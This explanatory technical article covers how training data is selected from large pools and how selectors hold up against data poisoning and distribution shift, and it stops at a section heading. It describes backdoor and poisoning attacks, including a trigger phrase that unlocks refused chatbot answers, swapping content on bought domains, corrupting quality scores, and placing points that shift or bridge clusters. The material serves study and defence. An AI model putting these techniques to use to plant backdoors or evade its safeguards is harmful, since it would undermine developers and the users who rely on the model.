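# Robustness of training-data selection to data poisoning and distribution shift

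## What training-data selection is and what it takes for granted

Training-data selection is the step in machine learning where a developer chooses the examples a model will train on. The developer chooses them from a larger collection called the pool, using a procedure called the selector. The number or share of examples the selector may keep is called the budget. An example can be a web page, a labelled photograph, or an instruction paired with an answer. Pools can contain billions of examples, so the selector is usually a program.

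The data a selector keeps shape what the model learns. An outsider who can influence the selection can therefore influence the model, a danger that researchers study as data poisoning. A subset that works well for one use may also work badly for another, which is the problem of distribution shift.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) splits every selection method into a utility function, which gives each example a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses those numbers to decide which examples to include and how often. The utility function can be simple, such as assigning 1 to a text of more than ten tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) and 0 to anything shorter, or it can estimate how likely a text is to be a Wikipedia article. The mechanism may keep everything above a threshold, sample at random in a way that favors examples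 with higher utility, or repeat the highest-utility examples several times.

### Why developers select, and where

The most obvious reason to select training data is the cost of training on all of it. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most language models draw on, held around 250 billion pages in late 2023 and was growing by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to Albalak and colleagues. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) adds memory use, energy use and the strict storage limits of some devices as reasons. Much of the web is also unintelligible or duplicated. Developers remove text for other reasons too, such as to keep a model from training on questions later used to test it.

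Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) report in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that DCLM-Baseline, a public pretraining dataset, keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl. They argue that with enough computing power the best filter may be no filter, because large models can learn something useful even from poor text. Their argument concerns ordinary low-quality text. They acknowledge that someone could construct harmful data, such as false statements in text that looks just like good text, and a developer who trained on everything would train on that too.

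Developers select training data at more than one stage of building a language model. In pretraining, the long initial phase in which the model learns to predict text, they mostly discard unwanted data. Instruction tuning comes later and teaches the model to follow requests by training it on example requests and answers. These datasets usually contain well-written text with few repeats, as *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) points out, so basic quality filters matter less and the difficulty is covering enough topics, tasks and user intentions.

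In active learning, the examples have no labels yet, and the selector picks which ones people will label. Moser and colleagues compare this with coreset selection, where the labels usually exist already. A coreset is a small subset chosen so that training on it approximates training on the whole pool. Many techniques serve both purposes, but in active learning the limited resource is human effort, and unselected examples never get labels.

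### One page's route into a model

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the data pipeline behind a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. It gives enough detail to trace a single page through the pipeline, such as a hobbyist's explanation of how to adjust bicycle brakes.

Common Crawl copies the page, and the developers strip away the web formatting to leave the text. They then filter out documents that come from blocklisted sites, are too short or too long, are full of symbols or internal repetition, or are not in English. These rules cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Next, the developers deduplicate the documents. If other sites have copied the brake page with only a new header, they keep the most recently crawled version. This leaves 9.7 billion documents.

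One classifier then assigns the page to one of 24 topics, and another rates its quality. The developers trained the quality classifier to tell general web text from positive examples, which were instructions with answers, conversations with chatbots, and plain-language explanations, so a high score means that a page reads like a helpful answer. The score doesn't depend on whether the brakes would work afterwards. Within each topic, the developers rank the pages by quality and cut the ranking into 20 equal bands. This yields 480 strata, which are groups that a developer samples from separately.

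With academic papers, code and other sources added, the pool holds a little over 9 trillion tokens, but the training budget is about 6 trillion. To decide how to divide that budget among sources and topics, the developers trained many small models on different mixtures and used their test results to predict which would work best. The final mix may include pages from the higher quality bands several times and leaves out low-scoring pages. It draws on about 3.15 billion web documents, a little over 1% of the original 252.6 billion. If the brake page is among them, it affects the model's parameters, and people who later ask the model about brakes see its answer without seeing the page.

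Other pipelines differ mainly in how they score data. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses fine-tuned language models to rate every document on factual accuracy, coherence, information density and several other measures. Some selectors convert each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar examples close together, and choose examples by distance.

The simplest version of the pipeline comes from instruction tuning. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) calls it select-then-train. The developer gathers *N* records from several suppliers, scores each one, and fine-tunes the model on only the *k* highest-scoring records. Because *k* is fixed, whether a record is selected depends on the other records' scores as well as its own.

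### What selection takes for granted

Moser and colleagues write coreset selection as an optimisation problem, and the formula makes its assumptions easy to find. For a pool *T* and a budget of *k* examples, the ideal subset is

$$S^{*}=\underset{S\subset T,\;|S|\le k}{\arg\min}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(x,y;\theta^{S})\big]$$

Here θ^S is the model trained on the subset *S*, *L* measures its error on an input *x* with label *y*, and the expectation averages that error over a distribution *P*. Moser and colleagues assume that every example in the pool *T* is drawn independently from the same distribution.

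That assumption rules out dishonest suppliers. Poisoning violates it, because a record that somebody wrote to change the model is not a draw from *P*. Ren and colleagues observe that studies of selection typically assume benign suppliers, and in practice developers often trust data because other developers trusted it. *OPEN-1B* (2026), for example, trains a small open model on four public sources and relies on their quality pipelines, adding only a few light filters, so whatever the upstream filters missed can reach its model too. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) calls manual vetting of such datasets infeasible and notes that developers frequently train on data without any security guarantees.

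Nobody can solve the minimisation directly either, because that would require training a model on every possible subset. A selector uses a proxy instead, and the developer has to assume that the proxy tracks training value. A developer who selects by distance assumes that examples close together in embedding space have similar properties. One who uses a quality score like the one in *Olmo 3* assumes that text which reads like a helpful answer makes good training material. That assumption can fail without an attack, when a score rewards style over substance. It can also fail because an attacker writes examples to score well, or tampers with the judgements the score is based on.

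The formula measures error over *P*, but users care about error on their own inputs. Albalak and colleagues take the view that the optimal dataset is the one that most closely matches the distribution on which the model will be evaluated. Some selectors therefore look for data that resembles a chosen target instead of imitating the pool. The target can be specific, such as a language, or vague, such as "high-quality" text. In either case, the developer assumes that the pool or the target resembles the data the model will meet in deployment. Distribution shift breaks that assumption, and it can do so even when every supplier is honest and every score is accurate.

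### Poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. A poisoned example is one that an attacker has added or altered to change what the trained model does. The poisoning rate is the share of examples that are poisoned, and it can differ between the pool and the selected subset.

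Attackers have different goals. An availability attack degrades the model on all kinds of inputs, as when a spam filter starts blocking ordinary mail and its owner has to switch it off. A targeted attack changes the model's output on a few inputs the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in a picture or a particular phrase. NIST notes that in a chatbot, the trigger could be a phrase that makes the model give answers it would otherwise refuse to give. A backdoor attacker needs access to the training data and later to the model's inputs, because someone has to present the trigger.

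Attacks with these goals also differ in how easy they are to notice. Availability attacks usually show up in routine performance figures because they lower accuracy, but a model with a backdoor can perform as well as a clean model on every ordinary test.

Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes the labels. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker changes both the example and its label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the example, and the label stays correct. NIST considers clean-label attacks more realistic, though they typically take more poisoned examples. It gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software or some other outside method assigns the label. The distinction applies loosely to language models. In instruction tuning, the answer serves as the label. In pretraining,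 the text is its own label, so the distinction mostly disappears.

### What an attacker can touch

An attacker's access matters as much to selection as the attacker's goal. Some attackers can only add examples, by publishing web pages, contributing to open datasets or selling records to a developer. Ren and colleagues study an attacker of this kind, a supplier who submits records but cannot change the selector, the clean part of the pool, the fine-tuning or the evaluation, and cannot see which records the selector kept. Added examples still have to get past the selector, but Ren and colleagues point out that most work on poisoning assumes the poison has already reached training.

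Other attackers can alter examples that already belong to the pool. NIST explains that some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The hobbyist's brake page could change between the day the publisher compiles the list and the day a developer downloads the page. Adding five poisoned records to 95 clean ones and altering five out of 100 clean records both produce a poisoning rate of 5%, but altering also removes five clean records, which does the most harm where such examples were already rare.

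An attacker may also use adversarial curation, which leaves the examples unchanged but corrupts the judgements that guide selection: human annotators' ratings, the reference texts that define quality, or the model that computes the score. Every example in the resulting training set may be genuine, so a search for planted examples could find nothing even though the selection serves the attacker. NIST groups adding and altering examples together as "training data control". Its lists of attacker capabilities have no separate entry for selection judgements, although it does count data collection and scoring among the new dependencies in the AI supply chain.

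An attacker's knowledge is separate from its access. Attackers range from white-box, who know the whole system, to black-box, who know almost nothing about it. The attacker in Ren and colleagues' study, a supplier, falls in between. It can score candidate records on a replica of the selector to learn how they rank against one another, but it cannot learn the actual cutoff, which depends on the rest of the pool and on the budget.

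### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and it can occur without an attacker. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts the common cases by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels, *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*), changes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, while the rule linking inputs to labels, *p*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. For example, a spam filter trained on office mail and then used in a school is under covariate shift, provided that both places would call the same messages spam. If they would not, the rule has changed, which is concept shift.

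Under subpopulation shift, the mix of groups in the data changes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training distribution as a weighted sum over groups, Σ α_g P_g, and the deployment distribution as Σ β_g P_g. Only the weights differ between the two sums, and *ProME* (2026) likewise says the proportions may change "even when the group-conditional distributions remain fixed". *Mind the GAP* (2024) illustrates the groups with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that researchers use to train hair-colour classifiers. Non-blond women make up 44% of it, blond women 14%, non-blond men 41% and blond men 1%. A classifier could get every blond man wrong and lose only one percentage point of average accuracy, but it would then be wrong on most of the photographs from a user whose pictures show mostly blond men. Subpopulation shift overlaps with covariate shift, because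 when the image alone determines the label, as it mostly does for hair colour, a new mix of groups changes only the distribution of inputs.

Since the developer does not know the weights β in advance, Yang and colleagues seek the model that does best under its worst mix of groups. A model's average error on a mix is the weighted average of its errors on the groups, so the worst mix consists entirely of the group on which the model does worst. Researchers in this field therefore usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on that group.

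Selection also changes the mix, often on purpose. In *Olmo 3*, web pages about mathematics from one specialised source make up about 0.4% of the pool's tokens and 2.6% of the training mix. A developer who knows which groups will appear in deployment can likewise adjust the mix to prepare for them. But selection cannot supply examples that the pool lacks. Yang and colleagues treat attributes that appear in deployment but nowhere in the training data as a separate type of shift. A selector can repeat the few photographs of blond men in CelebA as often as the budget allows, but if the pool had none, the developer would have to collect some.

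## How clustering and stratified sampling choose a subset

CelebA has labels for hair colour and gender, so a developer can count the blond men in it. Most pools have no such labels, and a developer who wants to keep rare kinds of example has to find them first, usually by clustering. A cluster is a group of examples whose embeddings lie close together, and its size roughly measures how common that kind of example is.

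### k-means

The standard clustering algorithm is k-means. The developer chooses a number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Place *k* centres in the embedding space, for example on *k* randomly chosen examples.
2. Assign every example to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the examples assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no example changes cluster, or until a set number of rounds has passed.

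Suppose each embedding is a single number, the pool is 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12, and the two centres start at 1 and 2. In the first round only the example at 1 belongs to the first centre. The other five belong to the second, which moves to their mean, 7.6. Now 2 and 3 are closer to the first centre, so they switch. The centres move to 2 and 11, no example switches again, and the algorithm stops.

No round can increase the sum of squared distances from the examples to their nearest centres,

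$$\sum_{x\in T}\;\min_{j}\;\lVert x-c_j\rVert^{2}$$

where *T* is the pool and the *c*_j are the centres. The algorithm can still stop at a division that is not the best one, because the result depends on where the centres start. A common variant, k-means++, picks the starting centres one at a time and favours examples far from the centres it already has.

The clusters also depend on the embedding model. In *Balanced Data Sampling for Language Model Training with Clustering*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) divided the 4.2 million examples of Open-Orca, an instruction-tuning dataset, into 2,000 clusters. Their embedding model processed only the first 1,024 tokens of each example. They used the same limit on a collection that included long scientific papers, so they clustered those papers by their opening pages alone.

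### Drawing from the clusters

After clustering the pool, the developer has to decide how many examples to take from each cluster. For example, the developer might need to select 50,000 documents from a pool of 1,000,000 that is divided into 100 clusters, the smallest of which has 1,000 documents.

Under proportional sampling, the selector keeps the same share of every cluster, here 5%, or about 50 documents from the smallest. Simple random sampling would also keep 50 on average, but the number would vary by chance, usually between about 36 and 64. Under equal quotas, the selector keeps 500 documents from every cluster, which is half of the smallest.

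| Documents in the cluster | Kept under proportional sampling | Kept under equal quotas | Share kept under equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 0.5% |

A document in the smallest cluster is ten times as likely to enter the training set under equal quotas as under proportional sampling. This helps if the cluster covers a rare but useful subject, but does harm if the cluster is small because it holds garbled text or text written by an attacker.

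With a bigger budget, equal quotas run out of documents. A budget of 200,000 would require 2,000 documents from each cluster, and the smallest has only 1,000. One solution is to take everything from the small clusters and raise the quota for the others. *MarineSet* (2026), which describes a collection of underwater sound recordings, does this by finding the whole number *n* that minimises

$$\Big|\,N-\sum_{j}\min(n,s_j)\Big|$$

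where *N* is the budget and *s*_j is the size of cluster *j*. If every other cluster in the example is large enough, *n* comes to 2,010.

The developer can also repeat documents from the small clusters. Shao and colleagues worried that a model would overfit to documents it saw too often, so their method, ClusterClip, limits repeats. It gives every cluster the same chance of supplying the next training document, but drops a cluster once training has gone through it five times. If training on the example pool took 1,000,000 draws, equal sampling would make about 10,000 of them from the smallest cluster, and the model would see each document there about ten times. ClusterClip would drop that cluster after 5,000 draws from it, and the other clusters would supply the rest.

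Shao and colleagues tested ClusterClip by continuing to train the language model Llama2-7B on 20 billion tokens of code, mathematical web pages and scientific papers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the model scored 48.84 with random sampling, 49.98 with equal sampling and no cap, and 51.05 with ClusterClip. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ClusterClip came last of the three, with 24.79 against 25.55 for random sampling. When they fine-tuned another model, Mistral-7B, on Open-Orca, ClusterClip beat random sampling on three tests but again lost on GSM8K, by 58.68 to 61.49.

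The cap on repeats made more difference than the number of clusters. On the mathematical collection, a cap of one repeat or of more than ten lowered the MMLU score, while cluster counts from 50 to 1,000 gave similar results. Without a cap, training went through some Open-Orca clusters more than 30 times.

### Hierarchical k-means

Equal quotas can still favour common material, because k-means tends to place many centres where the pool is dense. If a pool contains a lot of sports news, k-means may split that news into 30 very similar clusters, and equal quotas would then give sports 30 shares of the budget.

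Vo and colleagues proposed hierarchical k-means in 2024 to get around this. The developer runs k-means on the examples, then runs it again on the resulting centres, and repeats this for several levels. At the second level each centre counts as one point, however many examples it stands for, so the 30 sports centres may fall into one or two larger clusters. The developer then splits the budget among the top-level clusters, and then level by level among the clusters inside them. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) describes the aim as approximating a uniform distribution over the embedding space, which gives rare concepts a larger share than they have in the pool.

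*Understanding Ice Crystal Habit Diversity with Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) applied the method to 3.2 million images, using four levels of 50,000, 5,000, 1,000 and 200 clusters. *MarineSet* also used four levels, from 6,000 clusters down to 10.

### k-center

A developer can also choose examples by distance without fixing quotas. The k-center objective looks for the subset that leaves no example in the pool far from a selected one:

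$$\min_{S\subset T,\;|S|\le k}\;\;\max_{x\in T}\;\;\min_{s\in S}\;d(x,s)$$

Here *k* is the budget and *d* is the distance between embeddings. The inner minimum is the distance from a pool example to its nearest selected example, and the maximum picks out the pool example for which this distance is largest. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) used this objective to choose which images people should label. The objective suits active learning because distances between embeddings don't depend on labels.

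Finding the best subset is impractical for a large pool, so developers use a greedy algorithm. It starts with one example and repeatedly adds the example whose nearest selected example is farthest away. The largest distance from any example in the pool to its nearest selected example is then at most twice the smallest possible for a subset of that size.

The theoretical case for k-center is a bound on the model's error. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-Centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, prove a general version of it. When the selected examples lie within a distance *r* of the whole pool, their result reduces to Sener and Savarese's, and the average error on the *n* examples of the pool is at most

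$$r\,(\lambda_{l}+\lambda_{\eta}MC)+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − ε. *M* is the largest possible error on one example and *C* is the number of classes. The two λ terms limit how quickly the model's error and the probabilities of the labels can change with distance. Since the selector controls only *r*, the bound favours the subset with the smallest *r*. The proof also assumes that the trained model makes no error on any selected example, which Zheng and colleagues concede may be unrealistic.

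The main weakness of k-center is its sensitivity to outliers. If we add an example at 40 to the six numbers above and start the greedy algorithm at 2, it picks 40 next. With a budget of two, it then stops without choosing anything from the group around 11. In a pool this small, k-means with two clusters would also give 40 its own cluster. In a pool of millions, however, one outlier adds only a single term to the sum that k-means minimises, but it can still determine by itself the maximum distance that k-center minimises.

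Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling* and support it with a test in which they selected 2,000 images from each of three datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, a model trained on Sener and Savarese's selection reached 76.92% accuracy, against 80.91% for a random selection. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the two accuracies were almost equal. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, examined which images k-center picks when selecting 5% of ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs. About 48% of its picks came from the fifth of each class farthest from the class average, compared with the roughly 20% that random sampling would take.

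### Sensitivity sampling

Axiotis and colleagues propose a method that also favours distant examples but corrects for this preference. They want a small weighted sample whose total loss matches that of the whole pool, where loss is the model's error on an example. To avoid running a large model on every example, they run it only on the cluster centres and estimate the loss for the rest.

The developer first clusters the pool with k-means and measures the model's loss ℓ at each centre. Each example *e* in cluster *i* then has a chance of selection proportional to

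$$\ell(c_i)+\Lambda_i\,\lVert e-c_i\rVert^{z}$$

where Λ_i limits how fast the loss can change within the cluster and *z* is 2 for k-means. Suppose the loss at a centre is 2 and Λ_i is 0.1. An example right at the centre scores 2, and an example at distance 10 scores 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12. The distant example is six times as likely to enter the sample, but if it does, it counts for only a sixth as much. The weights cancel the bias that the uneven chances would otherwise introduce.

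The guarantee depends on a link between the embedding and the loss. For every example in cluster *i*,

$$|\ell(e)-\ell(c_i)|\;\le\;\Lambda_i\,\lVert e-c_i\rVert^{z}$$

This is a form of Hölder continuity, and it means that examples with nearly identical embeddings must have nearly identical losses. If it holds, the weighted loss of the sample differs from the pool's total loss by at most

$$\varepsilon\Big(\sum_{e\in T}\ell(e)+2\sum_{i}\Lambda_i\sum_{e\in C_i}\lVert e-c_i\rVert^{z}\Big)$$

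with a fixed probability, where *C*_i is the set of examples in cluster *i*. For ε = 0.1 the algorithm draws 207 examples, whatever the size of the pool. The second sum is small when the clusters are tight and large when they are loose, so the guarantee says little about a pool that does not divide into clusters.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Axiotis and colleagues describe a pool where one example has a loss of 1 and all the others have a loss of 0. No method can reliably find that example without checking most of the pool, unless the embedding distinguishes it from the others. The assumption looked reasonable in practice. On MNIST, the change in loss divided by the squared distance stayed below 0.06 for 99% of the examples. Axiotis and colleagues also found that clusters from a small language model's embeddings helped predict the losses of a much larger model on translation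 examples.

The guarantee is also limited to the loss of the current model, before it trains on the sample. Sener and Savarese bounded the loss after retraining, but under stronger assumptions. Axiotis and colleagues instead argue that a sample with the right total loss contains typical examples, so training on it should work about as well as training on the pool, though their theorem does not prove this last step.

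Axiotis and colleagues measured small gains over random sampling. They fine-tuned a translation model with 77 million parameters on about 1% of 4.6 million English–German sentence pairs. Accuracy was 0.59 with random sampling, 0.60 with their method and 0.70 with all the data. With 2,000 images, their best results beat random sampling by 0.8 percentage points on MNIST, 0.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The gain of more than 4% that they highlight on Fashion-MNIST is over Sener and Savarese's method, which did worse than random sampling there.

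### Searching for the mixture

Size and distance don't show whether a cluster helps the model with a particular task. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures this by grouping the data with k-means and training small models on different mixtures of the clusters. *Olmo 3* does the same with topics assigned by a classifier.

Diao and colleagues first sorted the documents into 1,000 clusters. They used classifiers to rate the text for overall quality, educational value, information and advertising, and dropped the clusters with low ratings, which left 240. They then merged clusters whose centres were close together into 16 or 21 groups (the paper gives both numbers), containing 800 billion tokens.

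The developers search for mixture weights, which set how much each group contributes, in three rounds. In the first, they train 64 small models, each on a different mixture, and test them. They then fit a predictor that estimates a mixture's test score from its weights, and use it to pick 32 promising mixtures for the second round and 16 for the third, refitting it each time. After training 112 models in total, they choose the mixture with the best predicted score.

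For the main comparison, they continued training a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. The model averaged 60.41% on six reasoning tests with the CLIMB mixture, compared with 57.93% with random selection and 59.37% with RegMix, the best earlier method they tried. The search had used validation questions from three of those tests, so some of the gain could have come from tuning to them. However, the CLIMB mixture also beat random selection on each of the other three tests, by 0.9 to 3.9 percentage points.

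Four groups made up most of the chosen mixture, and many of the others had weights close to zero. A developer who followed it would drop whole subjects because they did not help with the chosen tests, which is a risk if users later ask about those subjects. Diao and colleagues found that a model trained from scratch needed a more even mixture.

### Stratified sampling by difficulty

A developer can also divide the pool by a score, often a measure of difficulty, on the theory that a model learns more from hard examples than from easy ones. The forgetting score, for example, counts how many times during training a model gets an example right and later gets it wrong. The area under the margin, or AUM, compares the probability the model gives the correct label with the probability it gives the most likely other label throughout training, and a small gap indicates a hard example.

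The simplest way to use such a score is to keep the hardest examples, which works as long as the developer discards only a little of the data. Zheng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, using a small image-recognition network called ResNet-18. When they discarded the easiest 30% by forgetting score, the network reached 95.36% accuracy, slightly above the 94.33% it reached when they discarded 30% at random. When they discarded 90%, accuracy fell to 34.03% with the forgetting score and 28.06% with AUM, compared with 79.04% with random sampling.

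Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to poor coverage. Easy examples tend to be common ones, so a subset of only hard examples has almost nothing from the densest parts of the pool. They measured coverage as the average distance from a test image to the nearest selected image. At 90% pruning, this distance was 0.589 for random sampling, 0.631 for the forgetting score and 0.646 for AUM. k-center minimises the largest distance of this kind, but an average gives more weight to dense regions.

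Their remedy, coverage-centric coreset selection, works in three steps:

1. Discard a fixed share of the hardest examples.
2. Divide the range of the remaining scores into strata of equal width, 50 in their experiments.
3. Starting with the smallest stratum, give each one an equal share of the remaining budget and sample from it at random. If a stratum has too few examples, take all of them and divide what is left of the budget among the other strata.

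Unlike the equal bands in *Olmo 3*, these strata can range in size from a handful of examples to thousands. Sampling equally from each stratum, like setting equal quotas for clusters, gives examples in sparse strata a better chance of being selected.

For 90% pruning on CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues first discarded the hardest 30%, or 15,000 images. That left 35,000 images from which to select 5,000, and each stratum's share started at 100. They removed the hardest images because mislabelled images tend to look hard and do not help the model, and because a common example covers more of the pool than an unusual one when few images can be kept. The difficulty score alone cannot distinguish a mislabelled image from a correctly labelled example of a rare group. At 30% and 50% pruning on CIFAR-10, discarding none of the hardest images worked best.

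The full method raised accuracy at 90% pruning to 85.70% with the forgetting score and 86.08% with AUM. Most of the improvement over random sampling depended on removing hard examples. Strata alone gave 59.35%, well below random sampling, while removing hard examples without strata gave 80.62%. On ImageNet, the method reached 57.36% at 90% pruning, compared with 52.34% for random sampling, although that result comes from a single training run.

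### Comparison with random sampling

These results compare subsets of equal size, but the subsets took different amounts of computation to produce. To get the scores for CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues trained a network on the entire dataset for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. They then trained each network on its subset for 40,000 updates, which takes about as much computation as those 200 epochs. A developer who followed this procedure to train one network would use roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training and get a less accurate network. A random sample of 10,000 images also gave higher accuracy (87.98%) than their selected 5,000.

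In September 2026, Liu and Han tested eleven selectors on four image datasets, counting the time for selection as well as training. They set eight time budgets on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and let each selector use its best combination of subset size and training length. At each of the sixteen budgets, the winner was random sampling with equal numbers from each class, a fresh random sample in every epoch, or training on all the data for fewer epochs. No method that had to examine the pool before training won at any budget.

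On the full ImageNet, with about 17 hours on one graphics processor, training on all the data reached 66.17% accuracy and training on a class-balanced random sample reached 65.83%. Greedy k-center, applied within each class, reached 63.87% after spending about five of those hours on selection. Choosing a smaller subset would not have saved much of that time, since a selector still has to examine the whole pool. For Herding, a 2009 method that keeps the average embedding of the subset close to that of the pool, examining the pool took more than 95% of the selection time on every dataset.

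Some selectors beat random sampling at the same subset size. With 10% of Tiny ImageNet, Herding gained 3.91 percentage points over random sampling but took 2.65 times as long. A random sample could match that accuracy with about 14% of the data, and the time Herding spent on selection would have been enough to train on 30%.

Some margins in the budget comparison were narrow, and the smallest gap between a simple strategy and the best of the others was 0.20 percentage points. When Liu and Han randomly varied each cost estimate by up to 10%, a more elaborate selector won at least once on CIFAR-10 in about one simulation in six. The overall result is still strong evidence against using these selectors to train a single image classifier.

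Selection may be more worthwhile when the developer has another reason to want a small subset, such as limited storage or the cost of labelling. A developer may also reuse a subset for many models, so that the computation spent selecting it is shared among them. Random subsets can be reused just as easily, so the selected subset has to produce more accurate models. Coverage-centric selection might do this. When Zheng and colleagues used ResNet-18 to choose 10% of CIFAR-10 and trained a larger network on it, accuracy was 85.65%, against 78.94% for a random subset. Liu and Han did not include the method in their comparison.

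They did not test data selection for language models either, where the compute requirements can be quite different. Shao and colleagues spent 6.3 GPU hours clustering Open-Orca and 384 fine-tuning one model on it. For the continued training of Llama2-7B, clustering took 5.8 GPU hours and training took 1,216. Clustering took so little compute because their embedding model had about 100 million parameters and the language models had 7 billion, so even a small improvement could justify it. CLIMB's search takes more compute because it involves training 112 small models. Diao and colleagues trained the CLIMB and random-selection models on the same number of tokens, but did not give the random-selection model extra training to match the compute used in the search.

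Random sampling also ignores what a document contains, so an attacker cannot make a document more likely to be selected by changing its text. On average, the poisoning rate in a random subset equals the rate in the pool, which is an enrichment factor of 1.

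## How planted points distort clusters, and selection by the geometric median

A selector that uses distances between embeddings is easier to influence than random sampling, because its decision to keep a document depends on where the document's embedding lies and what lies nearby. Anyone who can add documents to the pool has some control over both. Planted documents can pull a cluster's centre away from the genuine documents, or make the algorithm merge or split genuine clusters. They can also lie far from everything else, so that a rule meant to cover the whole pool has to include them.

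### Moving a cluster's centre

k-means divides the six-number pool of 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 into two clusters, with centres at 2 and 11. If an attacker adds an example at 20, it joins the upper cluster and moves that centre to 13.25. A selector that keeps the example nearest to each centre would then keep 12 instead of 11.

An example planted at 40 instead forms its own cluster, as before, and leaves all six genuine examples in the other. This merges the two genuine clusters even though the planted example is far from both. A selector with a budget of two and equal quotas would then select the planted example and only one genuine example.

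If poisoned examples make up a share ψ of a group, and their average lies at a distance *D* from the average of the clean examples, they move the group's mean by ψ*D*. Poison that makes up 0.1% of a pool therefore moves the pool's mean by a thousandth of *D*. Many embedding models scale every embedding to length 1, so *D* cannot exceed 2. A few planted documents there barely move the mean of a large pool, but they can still move the centre of a small cluster, because they make up a larger share of it.

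### Joining and breaking up clusters

In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Ariu and colleagues (2013) attacked single-linkage clustering, which security researchers often use to group malware. The algorithm starts with every example in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. It stops when the gap between those members is wider than a chosen cut-off.

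With a cut-off of 4, single linkage also finds two clusters in the six-number pool, because the gap of 7 between 3 and 10 exceeds the cut-off. An example planted at 6.5 splits that gap into two steps of 3.5, both below the cut-off, so single linkage joins everything into one cluster. Biggio and colleagues credit this idea, called bridging, to earlier work by Dutrisac and Skillicorn.

The developer can separate the groups again by lowering the cut-off, but this may break up other clusters. Suppose the upper group were 10, 14 and 18, which a cut-off of 5 would keep together. After the attack, the developer would need a cut-off below 3.5 to separate it from the lower group, and that would also split the upper group into three clusters of one.

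Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker complete knowledge of the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings, but allowed it only to add examples. They also helped the defender by letting the algorithm switch, after each planted example, to whichever number of clusters came closest to the original clustering, which a real developer would not know. The table shows how many final clusters the most fragmented original cluster was split across, averaged over five runs.

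| Dataset | Genuine examples | Planted examples | Planted share | Pieces, random placement | Pieces, bridging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial two-dimensional data | 80 | 20 | 20% | 1.15 | 3.85 |
| Malware | 475 | 25 | 5% | 1.00 | 2.76 |
| Handwritten digits | 990 | 10 | 1% | 1.00 | 33.9 |

The bridging column gives the results for one of three versions of the attack, and the other two did similar or somewhat less damage. The planted examples mainly caused the algorithm to split the genuine clusters, and very little merging occurred. Even on the artificial data, the most mixed final cluster contained examples from only 1.22 original clusters on average.

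The digits were images of 0, 1 and 6, and each of their 784 pixels was one dimension. Images planted at random had no effect, because in so many dimensions they landed far from all other images and the algorithm gave each its own cluster. But carefully placed images increased the number of clusters from 3 to 100, the most the experiment allowed, when they made up only 0.2% of the data, or about two images.

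An attacker also has to turn a chosen position into a real example. This is easy with digits, because the pixels are the features, but harder with malware, which must still run and do harm. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) addressed this in attacking Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by behaviour. Their attacker, who again had complete knowledge of the system, added actions to existing malware without removing the harmful ones. They report that poisoning 3% of the samples could completely subvert the clustering.

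These results do not apply directly to the selectors developers use for training data, most of which rely on k-means. The 2013 study suggests, but did not test, that algorithms based on averages may resist poisoning better than single linkage, which depends only on the closest pair of examples. It also notes that k-means is so sensitive to its starting centres that nobody can reliably predict how its output will respond to changed data. This makes it harder both to plan an attack and to guarantee a defence.

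Both studies also tested clustering itself, but neither used the damaged clusters to choose a training set or trained a model on one. How much a fragmented clustering would harm a model depends on how the selector samples from the fragments. Proportional sampling takes the same fraction of each fragment, so the mix of data stays about the same. With equal quotas, a genuine cluster that breaks into 34 pieces receives up to 34 shares of the budget instead of one.

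### A small planted cluster under equal quotas

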